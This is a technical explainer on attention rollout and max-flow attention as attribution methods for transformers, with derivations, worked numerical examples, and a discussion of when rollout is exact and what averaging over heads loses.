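# Tracing attribution through transformer layers with averaged attention weights

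## What is attention flow meant to measure, and why is one layer's attention not enough?

Flow attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to what a transformer computes. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, process an input in a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes weights that set how much information each position takes from the others. These weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, but one layer's weights describe only that layer. Flow attribution passes credit back along the weights of every layer to the input.

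*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the best-known version, attention rollout, which averages each layer's weights, adds a fixed share for information that stays in place, and multiplies the layers together. The paper also proposed "attention flow", a variant that treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes. "Max-flow attention" is a less confusing name for this variant, since every method in the family traces a flow of credit.

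The method started with language models, and researchers now apply it elsewhere. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used rollout maps to represent where ViT-B/16, a Google image classifier, attends, and compared them with recordings of where people look in the same photographs. Fine-tuning on the human data brought the maps closer to the eye movements on all five measures of similarity and barely changed classification accuracy. PyHealth, a software library for clinical prediction models, offers rollout scores for the diagnosis codes, procedure codes and medications in a patient's record. Its documentation recommends the scores for understanding which codes drove a prediction, but also states that they do not depend on the class predicted. The scores therefore cannot identify which codes pushed the model toward one class rather than another.

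### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text, square patches in an image, or codes in a medical record. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position, so the vector at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

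Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. At position $i$, head $h$ multiplies the vector $x_i$ by three of these matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a score for that pair of positions. Softmax then turns the scores for each $i$ into attention weights $a^h_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, converts the result into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream at $i$.

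A little algebra makes the structure plainer. The value at $j$ is $W_V^h x_j$, so the head adds

$$W_O^h \sum_j a^h_{ij} W_V^h x_j = \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j .$$

The product $M^h = W_O^h W_V^h$ is the value-output map: it turns the vector of an attended token into what the head writes at the attending position. Software usually stacks the outputs of the heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals letting each head add its own result. With bias terms left out, the whole attention block is therefore

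$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, M^h x_j ,$$

where $y_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after the block.

The term "attention weight" refers only to the factor $a^h_{ij}$, one number for each head and pair of positions, which is all that an attention heat map shows. The separate $x_i$ term is the residual path, which carries the old vector forward unchanged. The matrix $M^h$ is the same for every input after training, and $x_j$ is the residual stream vector at position $j$ when the layer begins.

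Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The transformer that *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes normalizes before each block, so the $x_j$ inside the sum is the normalized vector. The masked language models in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) normalize after the addition. The feed-forward block, which follows attention, is a small network that processes each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

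Encoders such as BERT let every position attend to every other. Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which restricts each position to itself and earlier ones. For these models, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the sum with $j$ running only up to $i$. Many classifiers also add a special classification token (CLS) and base the prediction on its final vector alone, so a heat map for a classifier usually shows the weights from CLS to every other position.

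### Weight, contribution and effect

An attribution gives each input token a score meant to express how much the token contributed to a model's output or internal state. "Contributed" can mean several things. It can refer to how much weight head $h$ at position $i$ put on position $j$, which is $a^h_{ij}$. It can also refer to what the head added at $i$ on account of $j$, which is the vector $a^h_{ij} M^h x_j$. Even with a weight of 0.9, this vector is close to zero if $M^h$ maps $x_j$ close to zero. Finally, "contributed" can refer to the effect on the output. No quantity inside a single layer can determine this effect, because later layers may amplify what a head added, cancel it or leave it unused.

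Two other families of methods measure influence on the output more directly. Gradient-based attribution differentiates the output with respect to each input vector, which gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in that vector. Ablation removes, masks or replaces a token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. An attribution is faithful, under a stated test, to the degree that its scores match each token's actual influence on the model. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers* observes that attention analyses have typically just assumed that the attention weight represents the contribution.

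In 2019 three papers tested that assumption on models with simpler attention than a transformer's. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with leave-one-out ablation. On IMDB film reviews the rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also constructed very different weights that left predictions unchanged. For one hostile review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero in trained classifiers. Deleting the most heavily weighted item usually left the decision unchanged, and deleting items in order of their gradients often flipped the decision sooner than deleting them in order of weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in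 *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one example at a time, without regard to the parameters that normally compute them. They instead trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions with different weights. This worked, though the differences were less extreme, and on three of four datasets the substitute weights were poor guides for a simpler classifier. On film reviews that classifier scored 0.70 with them and 0.905 with the originals (on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1). Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, and that a plausible explanation need not be faithful. On faithfulness, the evidence favored the critics of attention, since Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing and confirmed that alternative weights exist.

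It is less clear how much of this carries over to transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry a running state, with a single attention mechanism on top. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) cautioned that results from text classification might not hold for tasks such as translation. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau still judged that neither side had a solid theoretical foundation. Their mathematical analysis favoured gradients and perturbations over attention weights, but it too covered a model with one attention layer.

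The 2019 experiments suggest that at least part of the problem arises before the attention layer, in the recurrent encoder. When Jain and Wallace replaced that encoder with a simple one in which each vector depended on a single word, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose from about 0.37 to about 0.65. In Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder, decisions flipped after far fewer deletions, and ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. A recurrent encoder spreads each word's information over other positions, so the attention weights apply to vectors that no longer represent just one word. A transformer does the same kind of spreading in every layer.

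### What the vector at a position holds

Abnar and Zuidema use the phrase "the key to the cabinets" as an example for a model that must predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. The verb must agree with "key", not "cabinets". Suppose each layer has one head, $M$ changes nothing, and there is no normalization or feed-forward block. Let $k$ and $c$ be the input vectors of "key" and "cabinets". The weights below are invented.

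In layer 1, the position of "key" attends only to itself, so its vector becomes $k + k = 2k$. The position of "cabinets" puts weight 0.7 on "key" and 0.3 on itself, so its vector becomes

$$c + 0.7k + 0.3c = 1.3c + 0.7k .$$

In layer 2, the CLS position puts 0.8 of its weight on the position of "cabinets" and 0.2 on the position of "key". A heat map of layer 2 would show "cabinets" ahead by four to one. What the head actually writes at CLS is

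$$0.8\,(1.3c + 0.7k) + 0.2\,(2k) = 1.04c + 0.96k ,$$

which is 52% "cabinets" and 48% "key". Most of the credit that belongs to "key" was sitting at the other position. Two layers were enough for that. By layer 10 the vector at position $j$ has taken in material from many positions, which had themselves taken in material from others, and it no longer stands for input token $j$. A large weight on it is a large weight on a mixture.

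Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much the 12-layer base version of BERT mixes information between tokens, using 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. For each vector at each layer, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token and divided the size of each gradient by the total to get that token's share. The median share of the input token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An even split over 58 tokens would give each about 1.7%, so even the final median was about six times an even share. Through the first three layers, the token at the same position was always the largest contributor. In the last two layers, another token contributed more in 30% of cases.

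In the same paper, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original token from the final vector, and it picked the right one 93% of the time. This is weak evidence against mixing, because the map only had to find the nearest match among the tokens of the same input, and a fairly small trace of the original can be enough for that. Attribution depends on how large the trace is compared with everything else in the vector. They also found that the added context was mostly local, with the closest neighbours contributing most at every depth they compared. This is more reassuring for anyone reading heat maps, since a late layer's map in BERT is then probably blurred over nearby words more often than it is wholly misplaced.

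These figures come from one older encoder and rely on gradients, which measure only the effect of small changes to the input. Other models will give different percentages. But the mixing follows from the equation of the attention block in any model where some weight falls on positions other than $i$ and $M^h$ does not map the vectors at those positions to zero.

Abnar and Zuidema saw this in a six-layer model they had trained on the verb task. Its attention patterns differed between positions only in the first couple of layers. In higher layers the weights were close to uniform, and the final layer's weights from CLS agreed only loosely with ablation scores. A nearly flat final layer is not enough to show that every token mattered about equally, because by that depth the vectors may all carry similar information, and the selection may have happened several layers earlier. Abnar and Zuidema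 therefore distinguish attention to embeddings (the mixed vectors that a layer attends to) from attention to input tokens, and they built attention rollout and attention flow to estimate attention to input tokens from attention to embeddings.

Both methods make the conversion using only the weights $a^h_{ij}$ and an allowance for the residual path. They trace where a position attended through the full depth of the network. Neither uses $M^h$ or the output, so the scores reflect what the heads wrote and what changed the prediction only to the extent that the weights happen to track them.

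## How does the recursive rule work, and when would it be exact?

Rollout keeps a list of credit shares over the input tokens for every position at every depth. Let $P_i^{(l)}$ be the list at position $i$ after layer $l$. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token, so $P_i^{(0)}$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Each layer then updates the lists by

$$P_i^{(l)} = r\,P_i^{(l-1)} + (1-r)\sum_j \bar A_{ij}^{(l)}\,P_j^{(l-1)} .$$

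Here $\bar A_{ij}^{(l)}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over the heads of layer $l$, and $r$ is the residual share. Position $i$ keeps a fraction $r$ of its old list and fills the rest from the lists of the positions it attends to, in proportion to the weights.

The rule corrects for mixing by dividing the credit for position $j$ among input tokens according to the list at that position. In the "key to the cabinets" example, CLS put 0.2 of its weight on the position of "key" and 0.8 on the position of "cabinets", whose vector was already 35% "key". The sum in the rule gives $0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.52$ for "cabinets" and $0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.48$ for "key", the same shares as adding up the vectors directly.

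Stacking the lists as the rows of a matrix $P^{(l)}$ turns the rule into a matrix product:

$$P^{(l)} = \tilde A^{(l)} P^{(l-1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = rI + (1-r)\bar A^{(l)}, \qquad P^{(L)} = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)} .$$

The last layer stands on the left, and the order matters because matrix products do not commute.

Abnar and Zuidema set $r = 0.5$. They write the attention block with its residual path as $V_{l+1} = V_l + W_{att}V_l = (W_{att} + I)V_l$, where $W_{att}$ is the attention matrix and $V_l$ holds the vectors at layer $l$. Each row of $W_{att} + I$ sums to 2, so they divide the matrix by 2 and get $0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$. The value 0.5 therefore comes from normalization, not from measuring how much of a vector a layer preserves.

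### Rows, paths and a random walk

Every row of $P^{(l)}$ sums to 1 because the starting rows do and each later row is a weighted average of earlier rows, with weights $r$ and $(1-r)\bar A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The total credit therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the final row for a position can be read as percentages. The token scores in PyHealth, the clinical library, sum to 1 for this reason. That sum can change afterwards when attention works on whole visits, because the software copies each visit's score to every code recorded in that visit.

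Multiplying out the product gives a second reading. For two layers,

$$P_{ij}^{(2)} = \sum_k \tilde A_{ik}^{(2)}\,\tilde A_{kj}^{(1)} ,$$

and each term is one path from position $i$ at the top, through position $k$ in the middle, down to token $j$. The weight of a path is the product of the weights on its edges, and the score is the sum over all paths. With 50 tokens and 12 layers, about $5 \times 10^{18}$ paths join the top position to any one token. The recursion adds them all up without listing them, because paths that meet at a position share everything below it.

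In a third reading, *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) treats the rollout matrix as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random walk whose next step depends only on its current position. The walk starts at position $i$ in the top layer. At each layer, it stays where it is with probability $r$ and otherwise moves to a position sampled according to the attention weights. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the walk ends at input token $j$.

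### A three-token example

Take three tokens, two layers and these invented mean attention weights:

$$\bar A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The zeros above the diagonal are the causal mask. Averaging each matrix with the identity gives

$$\tilde A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.15 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} .$$

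The last position's final row is a mixture of the three rows of $\tilde A^{(1)}$, with the last row of $\tilde A^{(2)}$ as weights:

$$0.05\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.35\,(0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.6\,(0.1, 0.15, 0.75) = (0.1975,\ 0.3525,\ 0.45) .$$

The first token's score of 0.1975 is the sum of three paths: 0.05 through the first position, 0.0875 through the second and 0.06 through the third. The second layer's weights from the last position were (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), by far the largest being on the second token, but rollout ranks the third token first.

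Much of that change comes from the identity matrix. Expanding the product gives

$$P^{(2)} = \tfrac14\left(I + \bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)} + \bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}\right) ,$$

so a quarter of the last position's credit never leaves it, half moves through attention in exactly one layer, and a quarter moves through attention in both. The four last rows are (0, 0, 1), (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.49, 0.41, 0.10), and their average is again (0.1975, 0.3525, 0.45). Only the fourth row involves no residual path, and there the first token leads, so a different $r$ can reverse the ranking.

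Repeated averaging also makes the rows of $P$ more alike. The usual measure of this is the Dobrushin coefficient, half the sum of absolute differences between the two most different rows. It is 1 when at least two rows have no token in common and 0 when all rows are identical. In the example it starts at 1, then falls to 0.9 after the first layer and 0.8025 after the second. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, show that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to one common profile, so the scores hardly depend on which final position is chosen. They found that the coefficient fell with depth in transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. They also caution that nearly identical rows are not evidence that a model has learned anything relevant, since multiplying such matrices tends to produce them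 anyway.

### Max-flow attention on the same network

Max-flow attention uses the same edges and numbers but treats the numbers as capacities. The flow through each edge can't exceed its capacity, and the flow into each intermediate position must equal the flow out. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen position in the top layer.

In the example, each path from the last position to the first token runs through a different middle position, so the paths share no edge. Each one can carry as much as its narrower edge allows:

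$$\min(0.05, 1) + \min(0.35, 0.25) + \min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.40 .$$

The second token gets $0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50$ and the third gets $0.60$. With more layers, paths overlap and might together exceed an edge's capacity, so adding up the minima no longer works. A maximum-flow algorithm has to find the best routing instead.

The scores (0.40, 0.50, 0.60) sum to 1.5 because each token's maximum is calculated separately, with the whole network available to that token. The edge from the last position to the third middle position has capacity 0.6, but the three calculations send a total of 0.85 through it (0.1, 0.15 and 0.6). *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the network construction and computes a separate maximum for every token because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. That competition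 also matters to a dispute over whether the scores are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff among players.

Sending flow to all the tokens at once would keep the total at 1, but it would not determine each token's share. In the example, (0.05, 0.35, 0.60) and (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) are both joint maximum flows, but they rank the first two tokens in opposite orders. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that such ties are common in practice. They built the network in two equivalent ways and got different attributions for every sentence they tried. To get a single best solution, they add a penalty that grows as the flow on an edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity.

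Max-flow attention also spreads credit more evenly than rollout. In the example, the ratio of the highest score to the lowest is 1.5, against about 2.3 for rollout. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, so each further layer shrinks the path's share. In max-flow, a path's capacity is its smallest weight, which need not shrink as layers are added. For example, a path of twelve edges, each with weight 0.5, has a capacity of 0.5 but a product of about 0.0002. Max-flow is also calculated separately for each token, so several tokens can use the full capacity of the same high-capacity edges, which makes the scores more even.

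In a three-layer network with ten tokens, where every position attends equally to all ten, rollout gives a top position's own token 0.2125 and each of the others 0.0875. Max-flow attention gives them 1 and 0.95, because there are so many routes through the middle of the network that flow is limited almost entirely at the two ends. In a deep encoder with diffuse attention, nearly flat max-flow scores may therefore carry little information about the tokens.

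Azarkhalili and Libbrecht give an example of such flatness in a real classifier. For the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", flow scores based on attention weights alone were almost uniform, and "smart" did not stand out. Their penalty favours using every edge a little, which may partly explain the uniformity. Abnar and Zuidema, however, considered the looser reading useful. They thought that max-flow attention indicates a set of important tokens, and that rollout's stricter proportions are no more accurate because they rest on so many simplifying assumptions.

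### Computing cost

For a model with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, computing one row of rollout takes on the order of $d \cdot n^2$ steps, which matches the figure Abnar and Zuidema give. The calculation starts with the top position's row of $\tilde A^{(L)}$ and multiplies it by each lower layer's matrix in turn, at $n^2$ multiplications each. Computing all $n$ rows by ordinary dense multiplication takes $d \cdot n^3$ steps. PyHealth computes all the rows and then reads off the CLS row, so it does far more arithmetic than that row needs, though it still requires only one forward pass through the model and no backward pass.

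Abnar and Zuidema give $d^2 \cdot n^4$ for max-flow attention. The network has about $d \cdot n^2$ edges, so the computation for one row of rollout grows in proportion to the number of edges, and the computation for max-flow attention grows with the square of that number. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, the three expressions come to about 3 million, 1.6 billion and 10 trillion, which are orders of growth rather than running times.

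Newer, faster algorithms run in time almost linear in the size of the network, according to Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, who still find the computation significant for long inputs and note that algorithms for such optimization problems generally do not run in parallel. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the network instead, by skipping layers, averaging neighbouring ones or merging tokens such as "predict" and "ed". Each of these shortcuts changes the network and may therefore change the scores.

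### When rollout is exact

So far the rule is only bookkeeping with attention weights. It becomes an exact description of a network under strict conditions. Suppose each layer computes

$$x_i^{(l)} = \tfrac12\, x_i^{(l-1)} + \tfrac12 \sum_j \bar A_{ij}^{(l)}\, x_j^{(l-1)}$$

and nothing else. Every value-output map is then the identity, the layer averages its heads, the residual path and the attention branch each have weight one half, and there is no normalization or feed-forward block. Suppose also that attention is frozen, which means treating the weights from one forward pass as constants.

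Under these conditions, every vector is a weighted sum of the input vectors, with the rollout scores as weights:

$$x_i^{(l)} = \sum_m P_{im}^{(l)}\, x_m^{(0)} .$$

The proof is by induction. At $l = 0$ the statement is true because $P^{(0)}$ is the identity. If it holds at layer $l-1$, then substituting it into the formula for the layer gives

$$x_i^{(l)} = \sum_m \Big( \tfrac12 P_{im}^{(l-1)} + \tfrac12 \sum_j \bar A_{ij}^{(l)} P_{jm}^{(l-1)} \Big) x_m^{(0)} ,$$

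and the expression in brackets is the rollout rule for $P_{im}^{(l)}$ with $r = 0.5$. Since the weights are constants, differentiating the result is immediate:

$$\frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}} = P_{ij}^{(L)}\, I .$$

If the attention weights stay fixed, adding some amount to one coordinate of input vector $j$ changes the same coordinate of final vector $i$ by $P_{ij}$ times that amount and leaves its other coordinates unchanged. The relation is linear, so this holds for changes of any size.

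The same argument works for attention shares other than one half. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers of this kind with a value matrix and a separate attention share for each layer. Its equation reduces to the one above when the value matrix is the identity and every share is one half.

Real transformers add the attention branch to the residual stream at full strength, without rollout's halving, so Biccari and colleagues sketch the vectors' evolution as a product of factors $I + \bar A^{(l)}$. That product is exactly $2^L$ times the rollout matrix, so if all the other conditions held, the scores would have the right proportions and only their overall scale would be wrong. Averaging the heads is a bigger problem because it can change the proportions. Transformers add their heads together, so eight heads with identity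 maps would contribute eight times the mean attention, and the right split between residual path and attention would be one to eight instead of one to one.

Frozen attention is the easiest condition to overlook, because the weights come from a real forward pass. Suppose a head puts weight 0.5 on each of two tokens whose vectors are the numbers 1 and 3, so it outputs 2. Suppose also that a small increase in either number raises that token's score before softmax by the same amount. With attention frozen, the derivative of the output with respect to each number is 0.5. Without freezing, it is 0 for the first number and 1 for the second. Raising the first number increases that token's contribution to the output, but also shifts weight toward the smaller of the two values, and the two effects cancel.

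*Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) makes the same point for a general head. The frozen derivative is the attention matrix times the value projection, and it is exact only if the attention weights do not vary with the input. Otherwise, the full derivative has another term that depends on the data and links many positions.

Freezing is legitimate when accounting for a single forward pass. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) froze the softmax weights in a range of language models, along with the nonlinear parts of the normalization and feed-forward blocks. At the given input, each model then became a linear map that reproduced its predicted output vector with a relative error of around one in a million at 32-bit precision. A linear map can therefore account exactly for a forward pass through a complete language model,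 but this map assigns each input token a full matrix, which can rotate, shrink or cancel parts of the token's vector, while rollout assigns each token a single non-negative number.

### What the conditions assume

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features, argue that no such method is free of assumptions and that authors should report them alongside the scores. The exact case makes it possible to write down those of rollout:

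- All heads in a layer count equally, including a head that writes a vector close to zero.
- Value-output maps are identities, so a head copies what it attends to without changing it.
- The residual share is the same for every layer, position and input.
- Layers contain only attention and the residual path, with no normalization and no feed-forward block.
- Attention weights stay the same when the input changes.
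- No particular output enters the calculation.

The last of these remains a limitation even where rollout is exact. If a classifier's output is the dot product of the final vector $x_i^{(L)}$ with a vector $w$, then in the exact case it equals $\sum_j P_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j^{(0)})$, so token $j$'s contribution depends on $w \cdot x_j^{(0)}$ as well as on $P_{ij}$. If these dot products are 4, −1 and 0 in the three-token example, the tokens add 0.79, −0.3525 and 0 to the output. The third token has the highest rollout score but adds nothing. The second lowers the output, which rollout can't show because its scores are never negative. Rollout correctly describes the make-up of the final vector here, but a reader who used it to explain the prediction would pick the wrong token.

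Recent mathematical work on rollout limits its claims. Rola states that the results do not cover the output projection, feed-forward block or normalization. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to study how attention spreads information between tokens, and explicitly do not treat it as a causal explanation or a faithful attribution of the complete model.

### Keeping one head separate

Abnar and Zuidema offer a way to relax the first assumption at one layer. To examine head $k$ at layer $l$, they keep that head's own attention matrix at layer $l$ and combine the heads in all the layers below:

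$$P^{(l,k)} = \left( \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A^{(l,k)} \right) P^{(l-1)} .$$

In the example, suppose the last position's second-layer weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) are the mean of two heads, one with weights (0, 1, 0) and the other with (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Keeping the heads separate at this layer gives attributions of (0.175, 0.45, 0.375) for the first head and (0.22, 0.255, 0.525) for the second. The largest attribution is to the second token for the first head and to the third token for the second head. The mean of the two rows is the ordinary rollout result, so separating the heads at the top layer loses no information and shows a difference between them that is not visible in the average.

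The option stops at one layer because heads do not form separate channels. A head in the next layer reads vectors to which all the heads below have contributed, so following head 3 from layer to layer would mean assuming that it reads only what head 3 wrote below. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but computed such single-head flows anyway. They report that the results were often easy to interpret because heads tend to keep their tasks from layer to layer. It is hard to see why that should hold in general, since heads are numbered arbitrarily. Reordering a layer's heads together with their matrices leaves its computation unchanged, so head 3 in one layer has no built-in connection to head 3 in the next.

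## What is lost when attention is averaged across heads?

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads of each layer "for simplicity". Averaging combines a layer's attention matrices into one, which hides how much each head writes within that layer. Once layers are multiplied together, it also hides which head's output a later head uses.

### When a mean weight is a fair summary

By the block equation, everything that position $i$ receives through attention from position $j$ is the vector

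$$c_{ij} = \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, M^h x_j .$$

Write each head's weight as the mean over heads plus a deviation, $a^h_{ij} = \bar A_{ij} + d^h_{ij}$. The deviations add up to zero over the heads, and the vector splits into two parts:

$$c_{ij} = \bar A_{ij} \sum_h M^h x_j + \sum_h d^h_{ij}\, M^h x_j .$$

The first part is the mean weight times everything the heads would write from $x_j$ if each gave it full attention. Averaging discards the second part. That part is zero if all heads put the same weight on $j$, or if they all write the same vector, because the deviations then cancel. It could also vanish by coincidence, but nothing in the architecture makes that likely. Since heads usually attend to different things, the mean is a fair summary only if they write about equally strongly and in about the same direction. (The first part has a problem of its own, which a single head shares: the vectors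 it multiplies can be longer for some tokens than for others.)

Take two heads and two tokens. Head 1 has weights (0.9, 0.1) and writes with strength 0.1, meaning that full attention to either token would add a vector of length 0.1. Head 2 has weights (0.2, 0.8) and writes with strength 2. The mean is (0.55, 0.45), so the first token leads. If both heads write in the same direction, what they actually add is

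$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.49 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.61 ,$$

or about 23% from the first token and 77% from the second. The order has reversed because the mean gives half the say to a head that writes almost nothing.

Averaging also ignores the direction in which each head writes. If the same two heads write at right angles, the lengths become 0.41 and 1.60, and the second token still has about 80% of the total. The average can be more misleading when heads write in opposite directions. Suppose two heads of equal strength 1 have weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) but write opposite vectors. The mean gives the first token 85% of the weight, but the net contributions are $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$ and $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, which are equally large.

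In trained language models, the heads' combined output is close in size to what it would be if all the heads wrote at right angles to one another. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared these two sizes in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. The sizes stayed within 5% of each other throughout the training of Pythia-410M, a small language model. In four finished models, the actual combined output was at most 17% smaller. Large-scale cancellation therefore seems rare, though some pairs of heads could cancel while others reinforce each other, with little effect on the total.

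Differences in strength between heads affect the results. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 336 heads, Maiorca and colleagues averaged the attention each token received over all heads and output positions. They compared this average with a measure built from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs. Over 85 documents, the mean rank correlation was 0.534 when every head counted equally and 0.635 when they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token. This length varies between tokens as well as between heads, so only part of the improvement comes from treating the heads differently.

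### What disappears between layers

Even if every head wrote with the same strength, averaging would still lose the connections between layers. For two layers with $H$ heads each, leaving out the residual path,

$$\bar A^{(2)} \bar A^{(1)} = \frac{1}{H^2} \sum_{g} \sum_{h} A^{(2,g)} A^{(1,h)} .$$

Multiplying the averaged attention matrices of two layers gives the same result as multiplying the matrices for every pair of heads, one from each layer, and averaging the products. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the result is an equally weighted average over all $H^L$ sequences of heads, or about 9 trillion sequences for 12 layers of 12 heads. The residual path adds the option of skipping a layer, but any two sequences that skip the same layers still have equal weight.

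A real network doesn't weight them equally. With attention frozen and no normalization or feed-forward blocks, what passes from token $j$ through head $h$ and then head $g$ to position $i$ is

$$\left[A^{(2,g)} A^{(1,h)}\right]_{ij} M^g M^h x_j .$$

If head $g$ does not read from the directions in which head $h$ writes, then $M^g M^h$ is close to zero and almost nothing from $h$ passes through $g$, but rollout still counts the path.

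Two types of head common in language models show how averaging affects the scores. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and leaves a trace of the preceding word at the later position. An induction head, in a later layer, uses these traces to find where the current word occurred before and attends to the word that followed it.

Consider the text "Ada Byron met Ada", with one token per word, and a model that should predict "Byron" next. In layer 1, the previous-token head marks the position of "Byron" as coming after "Ada". In layer 2, the induction head at the second "Ada" finds that mark, attends to "Byron" and copies it. Suppose each layer has one other head, which attends only to its own position. At the last position, the mean weights of layer 2 are then half on "Byron" and half on the second "Ada". In layer 1, "Byron" divides its attention between the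 first "Ada" and itself, and the second "Ada" divides its attention between "met" and itself. Multiplying the two layers gives

$$(0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25) .$$

The map gives all four words equal weight, because each of the four sequences of heads ends at a different word. Adding rollout's usual residual share of 0.5 changes the weights to (0.0625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.5625). "Met", which plays no part in the prediction, ties with "Byron", the word that the model copies. The first "Ada" gets the lowest weight, although the induction head would have found no match without it.

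The scores would be the same if both heads in the first layer split their attention evenly between the current word and the one before. The layer would then have no previous-token head, but its mean attention would be unchanged, so nothing computed from the mean alone can distinguish the two cases.

Keeping the heads separate would only partly help. The path from the previous-token head to the induction head leads to the first "Ada", so a reader who examined it would at least see a candidate for the mechanism. But the induction head uses the trace in its keys to determine where to attend, and flow attribution follows only what heads copy once the attention weights are fixed. The two heads' attention maps could line up even if the second head did not depend on the first. Testing for this dependence requires an intervention, such as switching off the previous-token head and checking whether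 the induction head still attends to "Byron".

### Learning one coefficient per head

If some heads matter more than others, one remedy is to estimate from data how much each should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) do this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), scores parts of a prompt by their influence on the text a language model generates.

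One of the researchers' examples shows why simply averaging the heads might fail. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards, then added a second sentence saying he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it generated the second sentence, head 4 of layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report. Head 22 of layer 6 and head 10 of layer 25 attended to words with no apparent connection to the sentence. When the researchers averaged all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token got the highest score.

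AT2 gives each head one coefficient, $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The parts of the prompt that receive scores are the sources, which can be tokens, sentences or whole passages. The score of source $s$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \alpha_s^{(\ell,h)} ,$$

where $\alpha_s^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that the head pays to $s$, summed over the tokens in $s$ and averaged over the tokens of the generated text. With equal coefficients this is the plain average, and that is where training starts.

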